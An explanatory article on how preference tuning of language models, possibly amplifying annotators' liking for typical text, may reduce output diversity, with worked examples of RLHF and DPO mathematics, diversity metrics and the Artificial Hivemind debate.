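# How human preference data that favours conventional responses may narrow what language models say

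## How human preferences are used to train a language model

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text before they learn to answer people. Much of the later training is preference tuning, which means training on judgements of which of two responses is better. Preference tuning did a great deal to make chatbots useful, but it also seems to make models' answers less varied. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the data behind this training, describes probability becoming concentrated on a narrow set of preferred responses. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the people who supply the judgements tend to prefer text that feels familiar, and training strengthens that preference.

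### A distribution over answers

A language model generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the response and repeats the process. The request "tell me a joke about coffee" has many acceptable answers, and the probability of any one joke is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses, and each reply is one draw from it.

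If the distribution is broad, asking for a joke five times will usually give five different jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the explanation above. It opens with an example in which five separate requests all return the same joke, in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

A setting called temperature changes how tokens are drawn without retraining the model. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, they move to about 69% and 31% at T = 0.5, and to about 55% and 45% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%. A high temperature can make the repeated joke less frequent, but it also makes improbable tokens more likely, including those that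 make no sense in context. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a study of predictability in models' writing and judging, cites a finding by Peeperkorn and colleagues that higher temperature is only weakly associated with judged novelty and more strongly with incoherence.

### From predicting text to comparing answers

Pretraining first shapes the output distribution by teaching the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but has not been trained specifically to respond to users. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised up to September 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the rights of plant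 breeders.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers gather prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses, still by predicting the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard. The team used about 13,000 prompts, and hired labelers wrote demonstrations. Later SFT datasets are much larger, and models write most of the text in some of them. Lambert puts the dataset for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at around a million examples, most of them synthetic.

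Imitation requires a person or another model to write good answers. It also leaves the goal unstated, which is awkward for a request like the coffee joke. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives humour as an example of a goal that is hard to define with objective criteria. Picking the funnier of two jokes is much easier than writing a funny one, so developers collect comparisons between responses.

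In the InstructGPT project, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The team of about 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, and any two of them agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single judgement is therefore a fairly noisy measure of what people in general prefer.

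Language models usually generate the responses that annotators compare. Developers sample these from the model being trained or a closely related one, because a model learns more from comparisons of its own typical output than from comparisons of output from elsewhere. This limits how much annotators can encourage variety. They can reward an unusual joke only if the model produces it, and the response they prefer may not be good, since it only has to be better than the other one in the pair.

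Preference judgements come from several sources. Professional workforces produce much of the data for the most popular models, according to Lambert. Ordinary users also contribute when an application shows them two replies and asks which they prefer, though some companies use these votes only to evaluate models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public site where the French government collects such votes and releases them for others to study. AI models now also act as annotators on a large scale. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. Nobody outside the leading companies knows in what proportion they use the two. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI data is less noisy but more systematically biased. An explanation that starts from human psychology has to account for the use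 of AI judgements, because a bias in human readers could reach them only indirectly, for instance through the human writing and ratings used to train the judging model.

### Turning comparisons into a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the next step is to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with its output altered so that, given a prompt and a response, it returns a single number. The standard way to connect that number to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It treats each response y as having a hidden score r(y), and sets the probability that a judge prefers the first of two responses at

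P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and the scores depend on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is 0, each response is equally likely to be chosen. If it is 1, the higher-scoring response is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it is 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

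A response's score rises when annotators choose it, whether they choose it because it is accurate, because it is long, or because its phrasing is familiar. The formula combines all these reasons into one number and does not separate quality from anything else that influences their choice.

### Optimising the policy

The language model being trained is now called the policy. It generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

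Training a language model only to maximise the reward model's score would severely reduce the variety of its responses. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the policy with the highest expected score puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example with two responses, where 51% of people prefer the first. A reward model that captures these preferences perfectly gives the first response a slightly higher score, so a policy that maximises the score never gives the second.

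Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. The policy then maximises

average of r(y) − β × KL(p, p₀)

where the average runs over responses that the policy generates, p(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and p₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one takes the average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient β (beta) sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity.

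This objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. In words, start from the reference model, multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale.

An example with two answers shows what β does. Suppose the reference model gives the mugging joke and a joke about cold brew with 50% probability each, and 51% of annotators prefer the mugging joke. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the mugging joke's reward is about 0.04 higher. The solution then depends on β as follows.

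| β | Mugging joke | Cold brew joke |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 2% |

With a large β the policy stays where the reference model was. With a small one, a difference that annotators barely registered decides nearly every reply. (These values of β mean something only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

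Now suppose that the reference model favours the mugging joke by 80% to 20% and the annotators are evenly split. The rewards are equal, so the factor exp(r(y) / β) is the same for both jokes, and the policy stays at 80% to 20% whatever the value of β. The ideal solution therefore narrows the choice among answers only if their rewards differ. A small but consistent preference for familiar phrasing would be enough to narrow it.

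Developers cannot calculate the best policy directly from the formula, because computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible response. Training only approaches that policy, and the training method can itself affect the result.

### Two ways of training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution by a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the reward stands alone on one side:

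r(y) = β × log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β × log Z

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The modelled probability that a person prefers one response then depends only on the policy and the reference model. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with larger adjustments when the model ranks a pair wrongly. In theory, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy given enough data and a flexible enough model, but standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores new responses as the policy changes. If annotators favour familiar text, their comparisons reflect that preference, and both methods pass it on to the policy.

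Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also removes the need for annotators. A program tests whether the solution to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code runs correctly, and the result is the reward. DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous in 2025, and Lambert reports that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models. Developers may now train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then train one final model to match them all. Preference tuning is one of several stages in this process, so the finished model's behaviour is harder to attribute to preference tuning alone.

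This stage of training can also narrow what a model says, even if annotators have no preference for familiar responses. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, combining a weak penalty with equal rewards for correct answers tends to make the target of training a concentrated distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs staying close to the base model once β is small enough.

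### The argument in four premises

The explanation from human preferences needs four things to be true.

1. Annotators favour typical text. Given two equally good responses, they more often choose the one that a base model finds more probable.
2. Reward models learn this from the comparisons and score typical responses higher.
3. Optimisation amplifies the difference, so that a slight edge in score becomes a large edge in probability.
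4. This process accounts for a substantial part of the diversity that models lose between pretraining and release.

*Verbalized Sampling* argues that human preferences are biased towards typical responses, citing psychology experiments that have linked familiarity and ease of reading to liking and perceived truth. It then adds a typicality term to the reward and derives a policy more sharply peaked than the reference model. If hundreds of coffee jokes are about equally funny, the policy favours the more typical ones, and it would do so even if the reward model and the optimisation were both perfect.

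Researchers dispute each of these premises. Annotators respond to many features of a text, and *compar:IA* warns that on open-ended prompts the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference, so annotators who seem to prefer typical text may be responding to another feature that tends to accompany it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* examined the models that score responses and found that tuning makes a model's writing more predictable but barely shifts its judgements towards predictable writing. Xiao and colleagues accept that RLHF can magnify a small imbalance but attribute this to the KL penalty, which carries the reference model's biases into the result however faithful the reward model is. How much preference tuning contributes to the narrowing is uncertain because researchers disagree about the effects of earlier training stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026)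 cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, whereas *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model and the dataset. Where SFT has already narrowed a model's answers, preference tuning can explain only part of the lost diversity.

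## What it means for a model's outputs to lose diversity

The mode of a distribution is its most probable value, and mode collapse is the concentration of a model's answers on one or a few responses when many good ones exist. A model that tells everybody the same coffee joke has collapsed, but one that always names Paris as the capital of France has not, because the question has only one right answer. To show that diversity has fallen, researchers need a comparison, usually with the same model before tuning or with people answering the same prompt. The result also depends on which differences between answers they count, and researchers decide this in different ways.

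### One prompt, many prompts, many models

Most studies send a single prompt to a single model many times and compare the answers. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) distinguishes this from diversity across a test set, where each response answers a different prompt. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might invent fifty different plots when asked for a detective story, but open every consoling message the same way, whatever the trouble. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports that Gueorguieva and colleagues found something similar in six models, which shared one template for empathetic replies.

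Variety across models is separate from variety within one model. Parikh's own study put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, up to eight times each. Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese. It showed no variety on that question, but it added to the variety of the whole group because other models tend to say cheddar. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, measures both kinds of variety. It averages the distance between ten answers from one model, and then the distance between one model's answers and another's. If the distance between models is large, a user who wants more ideas can get them by asking several models.

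If annotators everywhere like familiar text, preference tuning should push different companies' models towards the same answers. Shared pretraining data would have a similar effect, though, so similar answers alone do not show that preference tuning is the cause.

### Wording, meaning and stance

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) treats differences in vocabulary and sentence patterns as diversity of form, and differences in meaning as diversity of content. The simplest measures of form count n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. Distinct-2, for example, is the number of different two-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of two-word sequences. Longer texts tend to repeat more n-grams, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses a corrected version that divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected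 from the same quantity of random draws from the vocabulary.

Semantic diversity is how much sampled responses differ in meaning. Counting words measures it poorly because different words can express the same idea. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue* cites a study by Tevet and Berant in which human judges distinguished levels of semantic diversity better than levels of lexical diversity.

Stance is the position that an answer takes on a disputed question. Fifty essays on whether cities should ban cars could use fifty different sets of examples and all support a ban. A measure of topic or content would register the different examples but reveal little about the shared position. Researchers have to measure stance directly, for instance by making models choose between fixed options. Parikh cites two results that don't depend on how varied the models' prose is. In work by Santurkar and colleagues,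 models' opinions clustered around those of one demographic group, and a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety shows that models rank outcomes in the world almost identically.

### Turning variety into a number

Researchers usually measure semantic diversity with embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, and equals 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Embedding distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the standard diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of answers.

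Another approach is to sort the answers into groups that count as the same idea and then count the groups. The benchmark NoveltyBench does this by comparing each answer with the earlier ones. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting score as the number of groups divided by the number of answers, so fifteen answers in three groups score 0.2. A count of groups ignores their sizes, however. The effective number takes account of them. It is the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the observed set:

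effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i and the sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy.

Suppose a model is asked for a coffee joke ten times and gives the mugging joke eight times, a cold brew joke once and a decaf joke once. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.64, and exp(0.64) is about 1.9, so the ten replies are about as varied as two jokes told equally often. The table compares this set with three others. It assumes a similarity of 1 between copies of the same joke and 0.7 between different jokes. The exception is the last row, where every reply is a rewording of the same joke and each pair has a similarity of 0.89.

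| Ten replies | Different jokes | Effective number | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| Split 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| All different | 10 | 10 | 0.70 |
| One joke, ten rewordings | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

The first and last rows have the same average similarity, even though one set contains two alternatives to the mugging joke and the other contains none. Average similarity between pairs cannot distinguish a set with one dominant answer and a few other answers from a set with a single answer phrased in many ways.

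*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposed an effective number that doesn't require grouping the answers. The method takes a matrix of the similarities between every pair of answers, divides it by the number of answers n, and computes its eigenvalues, which describe how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the shares pᵢ in the formula above. For two answers with similarity s, they are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two identical answers score 1, two unrelated answers score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.7 score about 1.5. By the same arithmetic, the ten different jokes in the table would score only about 3.2, so the score makes more sense for ranking sets of answers than as a literal count of ideas.

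The Vendi Score can work well for ranking sets of outputs by diversity. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studied sets of research-style proposals, it matched the majority judgment of human annotators 87% of the time, more often than the other automatic measures. The annotators had first checked that every set was coherent, on topic and plausible. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also uses the score, computing it separately for each prompt and, for models that reason before they answer, only on the final answer.

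No single number measures everything people mean by diversity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses Andrew Stirling's scheme, which divides diversity into the number of categories (variety), how evenly items are spread across them (balance), and how different the categories are (disparity). Su and colleagues built collections of 10,000 items that differed in only one of these components and checked whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked the collections correctly. None of the measures responded to only one component. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its correlation with the correct order fell to about half on sentences from Wikipedia, and Su and colleagues advise against using it at all. A measure called graph entropy did best, with an average correlation of 0.88.

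That advice may be too strong for the studies discussed here, which compare perhaps fifty answers to one prompt rather than thousands of sentences on dozens of topics. How well the average distance worked also depended on the embedding model. It detected both variety and balance poorly with one model, both reasonably well with a second, and only balance well with a third. Still, nearly all the claims about lost diversity in language models rest on this measure or a similar one, so the result is a reason to want a second kind of evidence.

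### The same story sixteen times

Suppose a model writes sixteen fluent stories in reply to one prompt, and each is a paraphrase of the others. One begins, "A woman found a key in her dead father's coat." Another begins, "The overcoat had outlived its owner; from one pocket, his daughter drew something small and brass, cut to fit some lock." These openings share no words. If the stories differ this much in wording throughout, any count of n-grams will indicate high diversity, even though the model has told the same story each time.

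Measures of word variety can miss similarities and differences in plot. *Echoes in AI* (2025) collected 100 continuations by GPT-4 of Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*. A bakery served as a landmark in 16 of them. A word count could detect the repeated "bakery", but the study also found plot elements that recurred in different words and in different orders, which measures of lexical diversity cannot explain or quantify. *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a study of suspense, analysed sets of 100 predicted endings for stories from six model conditions. In every condition, between 59% and 60% of two-word sequences in the endings were distinct, but the conditions differed widely in how often the predicted events departed from the story's real ending.

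Embedding distance handles the sixteen paraphrases better, since their embeddings should lie close together. The distance will not fall to zero, because embeddings also reflect style, length and phrasing. The measure also has no set threshold below which the stories count as one story.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a language model to label each story's content directly in eight fields: a one-word summary, the main character's name, the location, the genre, the narrative structure, the cultural context, the type of worldbuilding and the dominant imagery. The diversity score is the entropy of the labels in each field, averaged over the eight fields. If all sixteen paraphrases receive the same labels, the score is correctly zero.

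The measured diversity also depends on which fields are labelled. If each of the sixteen paraphrases gives the heroine a new name, the entropy of the name field rises from zero to its maximum of ln 16, or about 2.8. The average over the eight fields then rises to 0.35, although the plot is unchanged. Whether that is a gain in diversity depends on the purpose. New names might be enough for a teacher who wants sixteen exercises but would not satisfy an editor looking for sixteen stories.

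### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models repeat themselves. The researchers extracted about 26,000 queries with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for their main experiment. Each of 25 models answered every query 50 times at a temperature of 1. The models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, a common setting. The average embedding similarity among a model's 50 answers to a query exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-query pairs. By comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

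Different models' outputs also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a collection of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 25 models' answers to each query and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. In their two-dimensional plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, most gather around "time is a river", and a smaller group gathers around "time is a weaver".

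Comparing random pairs doesn't show how high these similarities would be if the answers expressed different ideas. A random pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people answering the same question would produce texts far more alike than that, because the texts would share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary.

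Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured a stricter baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They collected answers to 50 of the original queries from 43 of the original models, then looked for pairs of answers to the same query that used different ideas, such as one metaphor about a river and another about a thief who steals hours. They identified these pairs by clustering the answers' embeddings for all 50 queries and, for 15 of the queries, also having a language model sort the answers by core idea from the text alone.

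| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | almost none | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| All same-prompt pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | not given | 81% | 61% |

The figures in the bottom row come from a test with min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety. Answers with different ideas already have a similarity of about 0.7, so the original baseline of 0.1 was far too easy a comparison, and an average of 0.8 is much less dramatic than it first looked. But answers to the same prompt still exceed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as answers known to contain different ideas.

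The stricter baseline is imperfect because it consists of models' answers. If models share a style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, the baseline rises and the comparison misses some of the homogeneity. Schaeffer and colleagues tested for this by comparing one model's answers to different prompts and found almost no effect of style, though they note that style could matter more when the topic is the same.

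The researchers then analysed content instead of embeddings. Fifteen newer models each wrote 50 responses with metaphors about time, and a language model recorded what each response compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor (18.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, the share of "river" rose to 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.9.

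The critics' own data show severe mode collapse, but they dispute the description of it as two clusters. The original responses support them, with "river" appearing in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so there was one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones. The distinction matters in practice because a model can already produce the rare answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt raised measured diversity. Time is also an unusually strong example of collapse. Across twelve topics, including love, travel and the internet, the most common idea accounted on average for 48% of the responses that could be classified, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3.

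The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote from it. It now describes the similarity of random pairs as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". The quoted version said the metaphor responses formed "just two primary clusters". The figure caption now refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the main text still refers to two "visual clusters". The quoted version also called for solutions at the level of training, while the current one presents both training and changes at the time of use as important parts of the solution.

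Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that usually does the same might be accurately reflecting human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowd workers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Parikh's census is a partial substitute. Because its answers are single words, a computer can match them exactly, without embeddings or a judging model. Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, and one answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories. When Parikh asked the models simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that the census shared with published norms, which record the answers people give when asked for members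 of a category.

When Parikh asked the questions without the instruction to reply in one word, oak still led in 95% of replies, so that instruction does not explain the pattern. The frequency of words in general text does not explain it either. A program that picked among the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would give the models' most common answer 12% of the time on average, while the models gave it 63% of the time. Typicality could still be a cause, because it depends on context. After a request for a tree, a base model may assign "oak" a much higher probability than its rivals, however common the word is elsewhere. Questions about trees and cheeses cannot establish how far models fall short of people in writing stories or giving advice, but the results do show that the convergence is not merely a product of embeddings.

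### When losing variety means losing bad answers

A base model often fails to answer the request. Suppose that ten requests for a coffee joke produce ten different texts, of which four are jokes and six are unusable, including a recipe and half a product review. The effective number is ten. After tuning, all ten replies are jokes, but there are only five different jokes, each appearing twice. The effective number has fallen to five, although the user now has five jokes to choose from instead of four.

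Any measure that ignores quality will count this improvement as a loss. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that noisy or irrelevant text can produce high semantic diversity, and recommends first checking that texts meet a basic standard. In *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), which compared repeated attempts at reasoning problems, base models gave the most varied responses, and much of the variety came from wrong ones. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so a model that stops making mistakes will look less diverse for that reason alone.

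Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose to measure diversity only among acceptable answers, which they call effective semantic diversity. In its basic form it is

number of different meanings among acceptable answers / number of answers sampled

Unacceptable answers and duplicates add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator. In the coffee example, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

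Their main test used computer programs, where a machine can check both quality and meaning. They rewrote 108 problems from programming competitions so that each specified the input but left open what the program should do with it. Models wrote 32 programs for each problem. A program was acceptable if it ran without an error and returned something on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. A second test used 100 creative writing prompts. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, rated the quality of each story and the similarity between pairs. The difference between two stories counted in proportion to the quality of both.

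The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and from Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, which build on them. This allowed comparisons between models with the same base model but different later training. The table shows how models changed from SFT to preference tuning, which here covers DPO and reinforcement learning. The figures are effect sizes (Cohen's d), which express a difference between two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually regard 0.8 as large.

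| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Diversity among acceptable answers only | −1.31 | not tested |

Preference-tuned models are much less diverse on an ordinary measure (second row) but more diverse when only acceptable answers count (third row). On the latter measure, they also exceed the base models, by 1.29 for programs and 1.53 for stories.

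When Shypula and colleagues compared only the working programs (last row), those from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from SFT models. Preference-tuned models still scored higher overall because so many more of their programs worked. Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 16 work and 12 of those are distinct. Then 75% of its working programs are distinct, and its score is 12/32, or 0.38. If a preference-tuned model writes 28 working programs out of 32, and 15 of those are distinct, only 54% of its working programs are distinct, but its score is 15/32, or 0.47.

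The result for programs is fairly secure, but the gain came mostly from reinforcement learning, where the effect was 2.49. The effect for DPO was 0.39, too small to distinguish from chance. The standard of quality was also low, since a program only had to run and return a value. Two programs counted as different in meaning even if one just added 1 to the other's output.

The evidence on stories is weaker. Shypula and colleagues report a large advantage for DPO over SFT, with an effect of 0.96, but their scores for individual models are hard to reconcile with it. In twelve comparisons between an SFT model and its DPO successor under the same type of prompt, the DPO model scores higher in six and lower in six. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with no examples in the prompt, DPO raised the quality rating from 68 to 90 but lowered effective diversity from 22.8 to 17.9. With two worked examples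 and an instruction to reason first, DPO raised effective diversity from 17.2 to 20.1. These figures suggest that better quality and greater repetition roughly cancel out in creative writing.

### Is the rest of the loss worth worrying about?

These results support the view that much of the reported loss of diversity comes from removing bad answers. Preference tuning is meant to make bad answers rare, and a model that gives fewer of them will have less varied output. People who sample a model several times want usable alternatives, and the evidence from programs suggests that a preference-tuned model supplies more of them. Only the loss of diversity among good answers would then need to be explained by annotators' tastes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separates the two kinds of loss for the open model Olmo 3.

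But the remaining loss can be large. Every tree in Parikh's census is a correct answer, so there were no errors to remove, yet oak still made up 95% of the models' answers. The river metaphors are acceptable too. When someone asks for ideas, names, jokes or stories, the value of an answer depends partly on what other answers are available, and the hundredth competent story about the same key in the same coat has little value.

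Whether a loss of diversity is noticeable also depends on how many outputs a reader sees. One person who asks for one joke gets a better joke from the tuned model and never sees the repetition, but a magazine editor who receives submissions from a thousand people using the same model sees it at once. *Echoes in AI* cites a study in which an AI assistant appeared to make individual writers more creative while making their stories less varied as a group, and another that found a similar narrowing in argumentative essays. Effective semantic diversity is computed on 32 samples from one model, so it does not measure an effect across thousands of users.

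A diversity measure that requires quality depends on how quality is judged. Programs can be tested automatically, but Shypula and colleagues used a language model to rate stories. If such ratings favour conventional writing, an odd but excellent story scores low and adds less to the measured diversity. Preference tuning would then appear to have removed bad answers when some of them were only unusual. Human raters could introduce the same error if they prefer familiar text, as the explanation holds.

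## Whether annotators prefer conventional text

To test the first premise, that annotators favour typical text, researchers need a measure of familiarity independent of the annotators' ratings. They use the probability that a base model assigns to the text.

### Measuring typicality

Typicality is how probable a base model finds a response to a given prompt. The product of the token probabilities quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

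total typicality = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)

Each token's probability is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each extra token lowers the total. A short response therefore nearly always has a higher total than a long one. The usual measure is the average log-probability per token, which is the total divided by the number of tokens, n.

The two versions can rank the same two responses differently. Suppose one response has ten tokens with a probability of 50% each, and another has forty tokens with a probability of 60% each. The total log probabilities are −6.9 and −20.4, so the short response is more typical in total. The averages are −0.69 and −0.51, so the long response is more typical per token.

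Averaging does not completely remove the influence of length. As *Is the Judge Its Twin?* explains, the opening tokens of a text are hard to predict because the model has little context, and a short text has few later tokens to offset them. One "story" that consisted only of the word "Silence" averaged −6.2, or a probability of 0.2% per token. Placing the writing prompt before the text reduces this problem, but a longer response may still look more typical partly because it is longer.

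Typical responses also tend to have other properties that annotators might like. In each pair below, a base model would probably give the first response a higher probability per token.

| Property | More typical | Less typical | How typicality and the property come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | "The moon hung like a silver coin." | "The moon was a thumbprint on a dark window." | The stock comparison is not the better one |
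| Fluency (ease of reading) | In a contract: "The licensee shall indemnify and hold harmless the licensor." | "If your mistake costs us money, you pay us back." | The expected legal wording is harder to read |
| Majority opinion | In a review of a phone company: "They kept me on hold for an hour." | "It works and I never think about it." | Most customers may be content, but contented customers seldom write reviews |
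| Length | "She takes her tea with milk." | "She takes her tea with cardamom." | Both have six words |
| Formatting | A letter of condolence in plain paragraphs | The same letter with headings and bullet points | The more heavily formatted letter is less typical |

A test of typicality bias therefore has to hold these properties constant.

### What psychology predicts

Zhang and colleagues, in *Verbalized Sampling*, base their hypothesis on several findings from psychology. One is the mere-exposure effect. In 1968 Robert Zajonc reported that people rated nonsense words and unfamiliar characters more favourably the more often they had seen them. They also draw on work by Reber and colleagues and by Alter and Oppenheimer that links processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, to judgements of quality and truth. *Symbolic Meaning Integration in Design*, a study of consumer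 products, notes that people generally judge easily processed things favourably. It also suggests that people who dislike ambiguity place more value on a design whose elements fit together.

In an exposure experiment, the researcher decides how often a person sees each item, so a difference in liking can be attributed to repetition. An annotator has usually never seen the response before, so these findings apply to annotation only if common phrasing feels familiar even in a new text. The hypothesis also requires the base model's training data to resemble what annotators have read. Both conditions seem plausible for stock phrases and everyday subjects. They are less certain for technical writing, because a base model may have been trained on far more of it than an annotator has read.

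The research on schemas is a weaker basis for the hypothesis. A schema is a person's set of expectations about a kind of thing, such as what a soft drink is like. Zhang and colleagues cite this research to support the prediction that people accept information more readily when it matches their expectations. But one of the papers they cite, *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989), reports three experiments in which people rated products that departed moderately from expectations more favourably than products that matched them or departed from them completely. *The Moderating Role of Prior Knowledge in Schema-Based Product Evaluation* (Peracchio and Tybout, 1996) reports the same pattern among people who knew little about the type of product. Knowledgeable people's ratings did not depend on how well the product matched expectations. However, when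 a company puts its brand on a new kind of product, people mostly prefer the product to fit the brand closely.

When people prefer moderate departures, their liking follows an inverted U, rising with novelty to a peak and then falling. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne popularized this curve in the early 1970s with his work on art and curiosity. *How Does Incongruity Perception Influence Product Evaluation?* points out that earlier tests of schema theory divided products into only three levels of incongruity, which is too few to locate a peak precisely.

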